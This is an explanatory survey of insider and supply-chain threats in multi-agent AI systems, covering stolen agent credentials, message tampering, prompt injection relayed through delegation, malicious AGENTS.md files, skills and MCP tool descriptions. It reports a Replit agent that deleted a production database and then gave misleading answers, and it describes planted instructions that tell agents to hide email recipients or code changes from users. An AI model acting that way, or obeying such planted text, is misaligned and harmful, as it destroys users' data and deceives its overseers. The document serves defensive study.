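# Insider and supply-chain risk from untrusted or rogue components in multi-agent AI systems

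## What is an insider in a system of AI agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a bank's payment interface. A multi-agent system is several such programs that exchange messages and delegate work to one another. Most organisations build these systems partly from models, tools and sometimes whole agents made by other companies or by volunteers they have never met, and then give each part access to files, accounts or money. In security, an *insider* is an employee or contractor who has legitimate access to an organisation and can misuse it. Third-party software in a multi-agent system can be in the same position.

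The August 2025 breach of a chatbot called Drift is one of the better-documented cases. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Drift on its website so that visitors could contact it. Drift was also connected to Salesforce, where Cloudflare keeps its customer-support tickets. The connection relied on an OAuth token, a string that a service accepts in place of a password when another program acts on a customer's behalf.

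Drift's vendor, Clari/Salesloft, hired Mandiant to investigate and published the firm's findings in its *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, an attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded the contents of several repositories and added a guest user. The attacker then reached Drift's servers at Amazon Web Services and took the OAuth tokens of Drift's customers. When CyberScoop covered the findings, Salesloft had still not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

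According to Cloudflare (2025), the attacker then used the stolen credential to log in to the company's Salesforce system at 22:14 UTC on 12 August. Two days later, the attacker spent hours counting records and checking how many queries the system would allow. On 17 August, the attacker bulk-exported the text of the support tickets in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare of the problem on 23 August. Cloudflare's staff searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, a kind of secret that customers paste into tickets while troubleshooting. They replaced all of them.

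Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, judged that the attacker mainly wanted credentials for further break-ins. They did not trace the campaign to a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* tied the thefts to a "third-party AI agent" in its headline. That accurately describes whose access the attacker used, but none of these accounts describes anyone manipulating Drift's language model. The attacker took the chatbot's credentials, which makes Drift a fairly conventional case of stolen insider access. An agent that itself misuses its access is a further problem, and it needs a more detailed example.

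### A firm with four agents

An employee at a hypothetical software subscription firm asks a system of AI agents to find a cheaper hosting supplier, move the billing script to it and pay the first invoice. A coordinator splits the request into tasks for a research agent, a coding agent and a payments agent. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes the typical multi-agent system in a similar way, as a central agent that distributes work to general or specialised helpers. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) reports that companies already run agents that write and execute code, manage financial workflows and direct one another.

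Some of the firm's components are types that barely existed a few years ago. A skill is an installable folder of instructions, scripts and files that an agent loads to do one kind of task, such as comparing suppliers' prices. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that lets agents from many makers use the same search tool. People find both in registries, which are public catalogues where anyone can install a component and, in many cases, upload one. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) puts the number of MCP servers in public registries in the tens of thousands.

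| Agent | Its work | Parts from outside the firm | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Splits the request and assigns tasks | A commercial laboratory's model; an open-source framework that passes messages | Can give tasks to the other three agents |
| Research agent | Finds and compares suppliers | The same laboratory's model; a skill by an individual author, from a registry; a search MCP server that a small company hosts | The web; the firm's shared documents |
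| Coding agent | Edits and runs the billing script | A freely downloadable model that a third party trained further; packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code | The firm's code; a command line |
| Payments agent | Pays invoices | The whole agent, which the firm rents from a payments vendor | The firm's bank account, up to a set limit |

The firm wrote the role instructions and set the permissions. Eight outside suppliers provided the rest, even counting all npm package authors as one, and the payments vendor has its own suppliers that the firm never sees. Each supplier updates its product on its own schedule. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats these independent updates as part of the security problem, because tampering with one supplier's update can alter an agent's behaviour several steps downstream.

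### Insiders, and three ways for an agent to go bad

An insider is any party or component that has legitimate access to the system, so every outside part in the table is an insider, though nearly all are presumably harmless. A stranger who emails the firm is an outsider, even if the research agent reads the email.

Researchers who study whole agents as insiders define the term more narrowly. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) limits it to malicious agents that take part as legitimate members and pursue a hidden objective. These agents use the same interface as the other members, whereas an external attacker tampers with prompts, infrastructure or communication channels. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) models a group of agents in which some are malicious and the rest benign. In each round, every agent reads its local context (what it can see of the discussion so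 far), then sends a message to its neighbours and declares a decision. An insider can read only its own context and produce only its own message and decision, which it uses to try to make the group's decision worse.

In the formal version, the insider has no special powers and can do damage only through ordinary messages and votes. Both papers, though, concern agents that reach a shared answer through discussion. The invented firm's agents can also take other actions. For example, an insider in the coding agent's role can run commands.

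A *malicious agent* is one that an attacker built to serve the attacker's purpose from the moment it joins the system. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) gives the example of a company that deploys a commercial multi-agent system in which the seller designed one role to consume excessive tokens, the units of text by which model providers usually charge. The agent talks normally and stays in character while it increases the company's bill.

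A *compromised agent* was benign when it joined, but someone subverted it later, usually through prompt injection, which means placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In the invented firm, the research agent might open a hosting supplier's web page that contains such text, hidden from human readers, and then recommend that supplier regardless of its prices. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, simulates compromise more directly, by adding malicious instructions to only one agent's system prompt (the standing text that sets its role). Smaller components can also be either malicious from the start or compromised later. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes a campaign in which attackers uploaded hundreds of doctored copies of skills and also infected twenty repositories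 of a legitimate developer whose access token they had stolen.

A *rogue agent* acts outside the purpose or authority that its operator gave it, whether because of an attacker or its own training. In Sotiropoulos's example, which involves no attacker, an agent on the coding platform Replit invented a maintenance task for itself, ran a command that deleted a production database, and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion.

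"Malicious" and "compromised" describe an agent's history, while "rogue" describes its conduct, so the labels overlap. A research agent that obeys planted text is both compromised and rogue, while the Replit agent was only rogue. A malicious agent that does its job faultlessly for six months while it waits for a large invoice has not yet gone rogue, so a defence that relies on spotting odd behaviour would struggle to detect it during that time.

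Usage in the field is looser than this. The nearest thing to a shared vocabulary comes from OWASP, a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software security risks, which released a list for agents in December 2025. Entry ASI04 covers agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities, and ASI10 covers rogue agents. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), describes ASI10 as involving misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, which sounds like a fault in the agent itself. A month later, Sotiropoulos's slides summarised the same entry as compromised or malicious agents that act as "autonomous insider threats".

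Security vendors differ on whether to classify rogue agents by cause. Snyk's *Rogue agents* uses one definition for malicious and compromised agents that leave their intended function or authorised scope. Trend Micro separates "subverted" rogue AI, which someone has compromised, from "accidental" rogue AI, which goes rogue without being compromised. Another instalment of the Trend Micro series adds "malicious" rogue AI, which attackers design to carry out attacks. Non-Human & AI Identity Journal's *Rogue Agent (ASI10)* says that definitions vary between vendors.

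PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* probably offers the most useful way to distinguish the two OWASP entries. ASI10 covers how an agent behaves once it has diverged. The intrusion that caused the divergence is classified elsewhere, for example under ASI04 if it was supply-chain tampering.

There is some evidence, though it is thin, for adopting OWASP's labels. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against a list of 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and OWASP's agent work had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. But the team used a generative model to help draw up the list, and one certified professional did the initial expert review. According to the abstract, no framework reaches majority coverage of any single category of threat, which is hard to reconcile with 65.3% overall.

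### Supply-chain attacks before agents

A software supply chain is the set of people, registries, builds and updates through which a component reaches the system that uses it. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with part of this chain, and the victim installs the compromised component.

In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had inserted a backdoor into Orion, a network-management product made by SolarWinds. The backdoor was hidden code that waited for a signal from the attackers. SolarWinds' own build process compiled and signed this code, and roughly 18,000 customers received it as a routine update. The attackers then broke further into the systems of a much smaller number of those customers, including US government departments.

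XZ Utils is a file-compression tool that ships with most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning its maintainer's trust, gained the right to publish releases, and in early 2024 released versions with a backdoor into servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it that March while investigating logins that took about half a second too long.

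In the terms above, SolarWinds was a compromised supplier and Jia Tan, as far as anyone can tell, a malicious one. Both attacks got past the two standard ways of checking a file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the content changes, so a customer can confirm that the file they received matches the one on offer. A digital signature shows that the holder of a given key approved exactly this content. SolarWinds' customers received a file with a matching hash and a genuine signature, but the company had unknowingly signed a compromised file.

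### What is different about agents

The most obvious difference is that plain text can act as code. An operating system asks for approval before it runs a program from the internet, but not before it opens a page of notes, and a coding agent may follow those notes. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the security firm Forever found a file of engineering guidelines on a customer's computer, and nobody knew how it had got there. The file was named AGENTS.md, which coding agents recognise as project instructions, and its 13 kilobytes of routine advice included a direction to install a malicious package.

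Forever's researchers tried the file on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a folder where the user had already worked. Codex followed the direction in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware. It refused a short, bare request to install the package, so the document's length and tedium seem to have mattered. The researchers then wrote a different attack for Anthropic's Claude Code, which complied about half the time. The tests establish that an attacker can use a text file for work that once required a program. However, they are a vendor's own tests, and the two rates can't be used to rank the products because the attacks differed.

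Other data suggest that attackers have noticed this. Ox Security, another vendor, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports some of the results. Of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 16% contained code that ran on installation or import. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and zero. These are shares of what Ox's own methods flagged, so they don't show how common bad components are, but they suggest that a scanner that looks only for harmful code would miss many of them.

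Agents also pick up components while the system is running. Cox, a security writer, notes in *Attacking & Threat Modeling The Agentic Top Ten* (2026) that OWASP's older list for language models concentrated on static dependencies, whereas ASI04 in the agentic list includes tools, other agents and even personas that a system assembles while running. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about existing defences: lists of a product's components, package signatures and vulnerability databases describe what somebody installed, but part of what determines an agent's behaviour arrives later.

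*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) points out that a skill can be a short text file directing the agent to fetch the rest of its instructions from a web address, and whoever controls that address can change them after the review. The invented firm's search server poses the same problem even if nobody intends to deceive. It runs on the small company's machines, so the code running in June may not be the code the firm examined in March. Ordinary software also has automatic updates and remote services, so the difference is partly one of degree. The newer risk is that a language model may take a remote service's answer as an instruction.

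*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) describes a chain of trust in which users delegate authority to agents, and agents rely on skill authors to determine how to use it. In the invented firm, someone nobody there has met wrote the skill for comparing suppliers, and that text now helps steer an agent that can read the firm's shared documents. Borrowed access is an old problem, since an npm package also runs with the permissions of whoever installs it. But a package has to contain the harmful code, while a skill or tool description can do harm with instructions alone, because the agent carries them out with its own tools. "The agent already has the permissions it needs," Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of Ox Security told Infosecurity Magazine.

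*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the intended order of trust in MCP systems. The host, the application that the user runs, makes the final decision about which actions to permit. The client inside it enforces the host's rules and cleans up incoming data. The host trusts a server only conditionally. It relies on the server to provide the tools it advertises, but should not blindly accept the data the server returns.

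Sotiropoulos's example of ASI04 falls into that gap. An agent uses a GitHub tool for a routine task such as listing repositories. An attacker has planted text in the metadata that the tool reads, so the tool's output includes what looks like a suggested next step. The agent treats the suggestion as part of its workflow and carries it out with its own authorised credentials, which may be enough to copy out private data or delete a repository. Unlike the attacker in the Drift breach, this attacker does not need to steal a token.

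## Why is it hard to change an agent's design from outside?

In the GitHub example, the attacker's planted text steers what the agent does on one task but leaves its model, tools and permissions unchanged. An agent's design is everything that determines how it behaves: its model weights (the numbers that training produces), role instructions, tools, permissions, code and links to other agents. Different people control these parts, and changing them usually takes access that a stranger doesn't have.

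| Part of the design | Who can ordinarily change it | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The laboratory that trained the model; for a downloadable model, whoever hosts the copy | Access to the laboratory's or host's systems, or influence over the data or environment the model trains in |
| Role instructions | The operator; for a rented agent, its vendor | An account that can edit them; for some coding agents, a way to put a file in the working folder |
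| Tools | The operator, who picks them; each tool's maker, who writes its code and description | The operator's settings, or the tool maker's server or publishing account |
| Permissions | The operator, and administrators of the services that the agent connects to | An administrator's account, or an agent that can edit its own settings |
| Code | The operator's developers and the maintainers of the framework | The right to publish or approve code, or control of the server |
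| Links to other agents | The operator; in some systems, the coordinator while it runs | The coordinator's settings, or a listing in a registry where agents find one another |

In the invented firm, planted text on a web page might influence the research agent, but it can't raise the payments agent's spending limit, because ordinary software enforces that limit and never reads the page. Role instructions are easier to get around. The model reads them as text alongside everything else, so planted text can temporarily override them without changing the stored copy.

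Many experiments on multi-agent systems, such as the TAMAS benchmark, skip this difficulty by starting with a malicious role already written into one agent. This is a sensible way to study a malicious supplier, who can write the role, but it leaves out most of the work an outside attacker would have to do. Anyone who can rewrite the payments agent's instructions has an administrator's account at the payments vendor, or equivalent access, and is already an insider. They probably also have easier ways to steal money than persuading a language model. The success rate in such an experiment measures how bad things get after a break-in, not how often break-ins happen.

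An outsider without the access to change an agent's design can still plant content that the agent reads, tamper with messages between agents, or supply a component and hope somebody installs it.

### Tampering with messages

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that an attacker can modify agents. Its attack, Agent-in-the-Middle, leaves every agent as its operator configured it. The attacker can intercept and change messages sent to one chosen agent, the victim. The attacker knows what task the system is working on, but not which models it uses or how its agents are connected. A separate language model reads the intercepted messages and writes the victim an instruction that fits the victim's role. The model then checks how far the conversation has moved towards the attacker's goal and revises its next instruction.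 The victim spreads the damage through messages it writes itself.

The team built systems of three to six agents with AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both the agents and the attacker. They tested four communication structures. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a tree, agents discuss in pairs and report to a parent. In a complete structure, every agent can talk to every other. In a random structure, the links change with each task.

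In the "targeted behaviour" attacks, the attacker wanted one specific bad output. The goal was to shift the answer letter by four places on multiple-choice questions in biology and physics, and to add a function that scans the names of the user's files on programming tasks. These attacks succeeded 40.7% to 98.5% of the time across all structures and both frameworks, and at least 73.1% of the time on the programming tasks. He and colleagues suggest that the other agents have little reason to object to the extra function because the requested program still works, whereas a wrong answer is easier to notice. Attacks intended to make the system refuse its task altogether succeeded at least 63.8% of the time.

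The 40.7% minimum isn't really a floor, though. The team wrote attack prompts at three levels of persuasiveness, and the main results use the strongest. With the weakest, success on the biology questions fell to 19.5% in AutoGen's tree and 13.6% in its complete structure. The victim's position also made a large difference. In AutoGen's complete structure, tampering with the messages to the last of three speakers, rather than the second, raised success from 43.9% to 95.3%. (The paper's Camel figures for these two structures swap places between tables, so AutoGen's are the safer guide.)

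An agent's role also limits what tampered messages can make it do. For example, according to He and colleagues, an agent that only analyses users' requirements can't put malicious code into the finished program. They tested this on two existing systems that imitate a software company. In ChatDev, tampering with messages to the chief product officer or the chief executive never worked, but tampering with messages to the chief technology officer or the programmer worked between 45.4% and 69.3% of the time. In MetaGPT, tampering with messages to the product manager worked at least 90.4% of the time, although product managers don't normally write code either.

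He and colleagues attribute the difference to how each system handles its messages. ChatDev specifies the goal and output of each phase, while MetaGPT passes work down a chain without any monitoring or correction. A job title on its own therefore seems to limit an agent very little. It helps if the system restricts what each role may pass on. If the invented firm's coordinator accepted only a supplier's name and price from the research agent, a tampered message could do much less harm than a tampered free-form report.

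In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that Agent-in-the-Middle is too obvious because it relies on overt persuasion and templates for each task. Their attacker controls some links between agents but can't alter the agents' internal states. They trained a small language model to spread its changes over several rounds of conversation and to leave a message alone when tampering would look suspicious. Each altered message also had to stay close to the original in meaning and wording.

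This attack succeeded in 71.8% to 95.3% of trials, depending on the task and structure. The team also had another language model inspect the messages for tampering. The new attack scored 67.5 to 82.6 for stealth, compared with 29.6 to 48.5 for the targeted version of Agent-in-the-Middle.

The comparison of success rates is somewhat unfair to the older attack. Yan and colleagues averaged the older attack's success rate over all three levels of persuasiveness, including the weak ones. Their own attacker also picks its goal to suit the task, and a trial counts as a success if that goal appears in the output. The stealth result seems more important to me than the success rate, because a monitor that checks for odd messages could miss much careful tampering.

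### Who can get between two agents?

Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) object in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* that attackers can seldom hijack communications in practice. This looks right for many systems. Yan and colleagues themselves note that frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly run inside one code environment, where agents exchange messages through function calls or between processes. An attacker who can intercept those messages is probably already running code on the operator's machine. Agents on separate servers send messages over a network, but TLS, the encryption that also protects web browsing, prevents outsiders on the network from altering them.

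However, TLS protects only one connection at a time, and some messages pass through an intermediary. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes API routers, services that let an agent reach several model providers through a single address. The router ends the agent's encrypted session and opens a new one to the provider, so it handles every prompt, response and tool call in plain text. The agent can't tell whether it has received the provider's reply or a substitute. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that such a substitution differs from prompt injection because the provider's model may behave as intended, and the router changes its harmless reply before the coding agent acts on it.

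Digital signatures on the messages would expose such changes. But according to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, agents typically communicate without cryptographic authentication. Part of the reason, according to *MIRROR* (2026), is that somebody has to issue, store and replace private keys inside each agent framework, and the components of these systems are prone to leaking what they hold. *MIRROR* proposes a different defence against dishonest intermediaries, but it doesn't protect against a compromised agent. Signatures wouldn't either, because a compromised agent can sign its own bad messages.

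The success rates for message tampering therefore apply to an attacker who already has access to the messages, which is hard to get. The easiest way to get it may be to run the router. But the hypothetical firm would have to choose that router, so the router's owner would be a supplier with insider access.

An attacker who supplies a component can also gain a way to write to the agent's design directly. *MalTool* (2026) describes malicious tools that insert or delete records in an agent's memory, or fetch an attacker's code into the agent's workspace for later use. NVIDIA describes an attack in which a compromised code library detects that it is running inside Codex and writes a malicious AGENTS.md file, with instructions to add a five-minute delay to a program and leave the change out of the summary for human reviewers. OpenAI concluded that this didn't significantly raise the risk beyond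 that of any compromised library. That seems fair as far as access goes, because a malicious library inside the build can already do a lot of damage, but the instruction file also makes the agent help hide the change.

### Entering through an exposed agent

An attacker who can't reach the messages or supply a component has to act through whatever the system reads. Liang and colleagues use the term "edge agents" for agents that deal directly with web pages, documents and other outside material. The research agent in the invented firm is an edge agent.

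Two existing attacks designed for single agents succeeded in 36.7% to 76.7% of attempts on a single-agent system, but in none on three multi-agent frameworks (Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL). These figures somewhat overstate the difference, because a single agent only had to click a malicious pop-up or give a wrong output, while a multi-agent system had to carry out a harmful action such as deleting a file. Still, in LangManus the pop-up fooled the browser agent, and the attack failed because the command never reached an agent that could delete anything.

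Their own attack passes the command along through the system's normal delegation. The attacker first questions the system through its public interface and infers from the answers which agents exist and which report to which others. The attacker then plants a request on a web page, worded as a legitimate subtask so that each agent has a plausible reason to forward it. In their LangManus example, the browser agent passes the request to a supervisor, the supervisor passes it to a planner, and the planner assigns it to the file manager, which deletes the file.

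This worked in 40% to 78% of attempts across the three frameworks, five communication structures and three models, and in 85% of attempts on two real applications. The attacker had no access to model weights, memory or messages between agents. No one needed to change the design, because the file manager could already delete files and the planner could already tell it to. In the invented firm, the equivalent would be a web page whose text passes from the research agent through the coordinator to the coding agent, which has a command line.

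The attacker needs to question the system and read its final answers. A public chatbot allows this, but the invented firm's internal system presumably doesn't, so a stranger would have to guess the layout, or know it because the firm uses a popular framework with its default settings. Keeping the layout secret gives little protection if an attacker can question the system. The reconstructed layouts averaged 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and invented agents and links. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all at least a year old by now, so I wouldn't treat the success rates as current.

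### The Downloads folder

Forever's researchers found an instruction file on a customer's computer that is harder to reconcile with the idea that outsiders can't change an agent's design. The attack changed what the agent had stored, and the change outlasted the session. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that Forever published the case on 22 October 2026.

A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking or approving anything. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration of this step, which saved a harmless file. Help Net Security explains that Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in trusted folders, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. When Forever's researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it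 added a server to its own settings before it installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so later sessions loaded the attacker's server whichever project the user opened.

In the file they wrote for Claude Code, the researchers also targeted a stored setting. They asked the agent to send its requests through what looked like a company's internal gateway but was their own server. Each request carried the user's login token, and they used a captured token to take over the account. The next time Claude Code started in that folder, their server could pose as the model and send it commands. A helper agent started by Claude Code would connect through the same server.

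An outsider therefore changed which tools Codex loaded and where Claude Code sent its requests. The website never had access to either settings file, but it could write to a folder, the agent treated a file in that folder as instructions, and the agent could write to its own settings. Removing any one of these conditions should make the attack fail, or at least end with the session. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is doing its job. It advises keeping agents out of Downloads, reading any instruction file that somebody else wrote, and checking the settings for unfamiliar servers. About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in Downloads at least sometimes, so the practice may be fairly common, though one vendor's customers are not a random sample.

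Project folders are like Downloads in this respect. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* covers research by the security firm Check Point on the files that come with a software project. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor read a project's instructions automatically at the start of a session. Check Point also found that one settings file could make Claude Code run an attacker's command as soon as it opened the project, and that another could start a malicious MCP server without a warning. Those flaws now have fixes, but agents still read project instructions automatically, so whoever supplies the project can write part of the agent's design.

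The usual safeguard is a prompt that asks whether the user trusts the folder. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Gal Weizman of Forever says a coding agent is unusable without that approval, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". If he is right, the prompt records the user's consent but does little to keep outsiders from writing the agent's instructions.

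How hard it is to change an agent's design therefore depends on who can write to it, which varies widely between agents. A stranger would have to break into the payments vendor to rewrite the payments agent, but a coding agent that works in Downloads takes instructions from any website that can save a file there. To find out how hard a given agent is to change, an operator has to list every person, program and website that can write to each part of its design, including the agent itself.

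### What the buyer can't reach

The restrictions that keep strangers out of the payments agent also apply to the firm that rents it, so the firm can't read the agent's weights, code or role instructions. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that a multi-agent system's behaviour depends partly on the hidden system prompts of remote agents and on the hidden wrappers that their hosts put around each request. Even an honest vendor may pass the firm's data through intermediaries that the firm doesn't know about. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) observes that users of such closed systems can't see how their inputs are handled, and that someone can tamper with data before it reaches the model or after it leaves, even when the channels are encrypted.

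The firm could question the rented agent about its instructions, much as Liang and colleagues did. That might work on an honest agent, but a malicious one can lie. The firm could also test it with sample invoices, but an agent that waits for one large invoice before misbehaving would pass.

The buyer can't fix an agent's flaws either. Forever found that the browsers built into Codex and VS Code let a single local file read the rest of the user's disk. It reported the Codex flaw to OpenAI on 27 July, and neither product had a fix by 29 October. In the meantime, users' main protection was to avoid opening unfamiliar projects in either tool. Those products at least run on the user's own computer, whereas the payments vendor's agent runs on servers the firm will never see, and the vendor can make it better or worse overnight.

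The Drift breach left Cloudflare in this position. It could replace the API tokens the attacker had copied, but it could not secure Salesloft's GitHub account or detect that someone had got into it.

The firm does control what the payments agent can see and do. It can give the agent a separate bank account with a small balance, show it only the invoices that are due, and require a person to approve any new payee. The firm or its bank enforces these limits outside the agent, so they hold no matter how the vendor, or someone who has broken into the vendor, changes the agent's design. The agent can still steal whatever is in the account.

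## How do malicious skills, tools and agents enter through third parties?

An attacker can publish a component that looks useful and wait for somebody to install it, without having to intercept messages or guess which web page an agent will read. Before the invented firm's research agent could use the price-comparison skill, the skill's author had to get it into a registry, and someone at the firm, or the agent itself, had to find it there and choose it over the alternatives. The agent then had to install it, load it and perhaps update it later. Attackers have found ways to exploit each of these steps.

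### Getting listed

An attacker could get a malicious skill into a third-party registry without submitting it, just by putting it in a public GitHub repository. Skills first appeared in Anthropic's Claude Code in October 2025, and as of January 2026 no maker of agents ran an official registry that covered all the skills in use. Independent sites instead crawled GitHub and indexed the skills they found. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 98,380 skills from the two largest of these sites, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, neither of which vetted what it listed. Writing a malicious skill also takes little expertise. Liu and colleagues compare it to writing a phishing email, whereas a malicious browser extension requires some programming.

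To find the malicious ones, the team scanned every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as collecting passwords or instructing the agent to ignore its user. This left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each one for up to a minute in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and watched whether it sent these anywhere or contacted an undocumented address. Of the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously, two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious after reading the code and logs. The registries later removed all 157.

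The study confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of those listed. The true number is probably higher, but its upper limit is very uncertain. The team rechecked a tenth of the candidates it had not confirmed. Of these, 1.9% were real attacks that needed several sessions to run, which would mean about 80 more among all the candidates. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the minute. Nobody had seen these skills do any harm, but if all of them were malicious, the total would be around 4,000, or 4% of everything listed.

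### Lookalikes and copies

ClawHub is a registry of skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and counted 341 malicious ones, 335 of which it attributed to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc (covered in The Hacker News, 2026). Koi sells software that controls what employees install, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but it published the names of all 341 skills, so others can check the count.

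The attackers relied heavily on names. They published 29 skills under variants of ClawHub's own name, including misspellings such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", and 28 disguised as automatic updaters. Another 111 were advertised as help with cryptocurrency. The attackers published many of the skills repeatedly, changing only a random suffix in the name, so someone who searched for a YouTube summariser could find more than two dozen malicious ones.

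The skill's documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section listed a required program that was actually malware. On Windows, the malware came in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners can't open. On a Mac, it was Atomic Stealer, a password-stealing program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. The attack worked if either the user or the agent followed the installation instructions.

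Other attackers copy a skill that already works. Liu and colleagues found a near-exact copy of a skill for making PowerPoint files, with three lines added to the original 484. The new lines directed the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to the attacker's server. The copy still made slides, and a person who compared the two skills casually would probably miss the difference.

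Published counts of malicious skills vary enormously:

| Source | Where and when | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Sells security products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Yes |
| Koi, updated | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | No |

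*MalSkills* (2026), an academic study of about 150,000 skills from seven registries, found a rate close to the low figure. Its software flagged 620 skills, and reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious, roughly 0.3% of the skills studied. The highest figure comes from Bitdefender, another security vendor. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first few weeks.

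A few bulk publishers explain much of the gap. Without ClawHavoc, Koi's count falls to 6 skills out of 2,857, or 0.2%. A single publisher accounts for 85 of the 157 malicious skills Liu and colleagues found. That publisher impersonated 85 brands, and each skill contained the same 26 lines of text assuring users that their credentials would stay private. *MalSkillBench* (2026) also attributes most of the 703 malicious skills it gathered from ClawHub to a few large campaigns. A registry's share of malicious skills on a given day may therefore depend mainly on whether a bulk publisher has recently uploaded to it and whether anyone has removed those skills.

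Some much larger percentages measure how many skills are risky, not how many are malicious. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, and a Cisco scanner that rated 10.7% as critical. But a skill can request too much access without any bad intent, and some skills need sensitive access to work, such as a password manager that has to read passwords. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues for measuring excessive access and malicious intent separately.

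### Installing and loading a skill

An installed skill operates with the user's access, so an attacker doesn't need a software flaw to get in. The attack still depends on the agent reading the skill and acting on it.

Most agents load skills in stages to save space in the model's context, the text it can consider at once. The agent starts with only each skill's name and description. When a task seems to match a skill, the agent opens the skill's main file, SKILL.md, and opens other files only if SKILL.md refers to them. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* reports that OpenClaw's standing instructions list the installed skills and direct the agent to read the matching file and follow it. In one test, the researchers put a harmless command in a skill's list of inputs, as one of the values. The user asked only that the agent use the skill, and the agent ran the command.

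Researchers found 104 weaknesses in 11 open-source agents that let text from a skill reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a private file, without adequate checks. When they gave the agents the same text as an ordinary user prompt, only 33 of the 104 attacks still worked. Part of the drop is presumably because some of the skill's text passes through installation code that a prompt never reaches. Even so, the result suggests that an instruction can be more dangerous inside a skill than in a user's message.

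The 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues studied mostly used this position to steal. Of these, 110 had the agent download and run outside code, usually to collect credentials, without trying to override the agent's other instructions. Another 16 tried to control the agent through text alone. One of these, an email skill, directed the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient and not to mention it. A Slack skill banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. A few skills attacked other parts of the system. One sent all of the agent's requests meant for Claude through the attacker's server, which substituted a different model.

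The team found 84.2% of the harmful elements in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in program code. *MalSkillBench* concludes that most of its ClawHub sample was conventional malware packaged as skills. The two findings are compatible because the harmful text is often just a direction to download an ordinary password stealer. Exceptions include two skills in *MalSkillBench* that rewrote the agent's identity and goals.

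### Why a tool's description matters

Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains how an MCP server can influence an agent before the agent uses any of the server's tools. When an application connects to a server, it requests a list of the server's tools and puts their names and descriptions into the model's context. A malicious instruction in one of those descriptions enters the context too, and the model may carry it out with tools from a different server.

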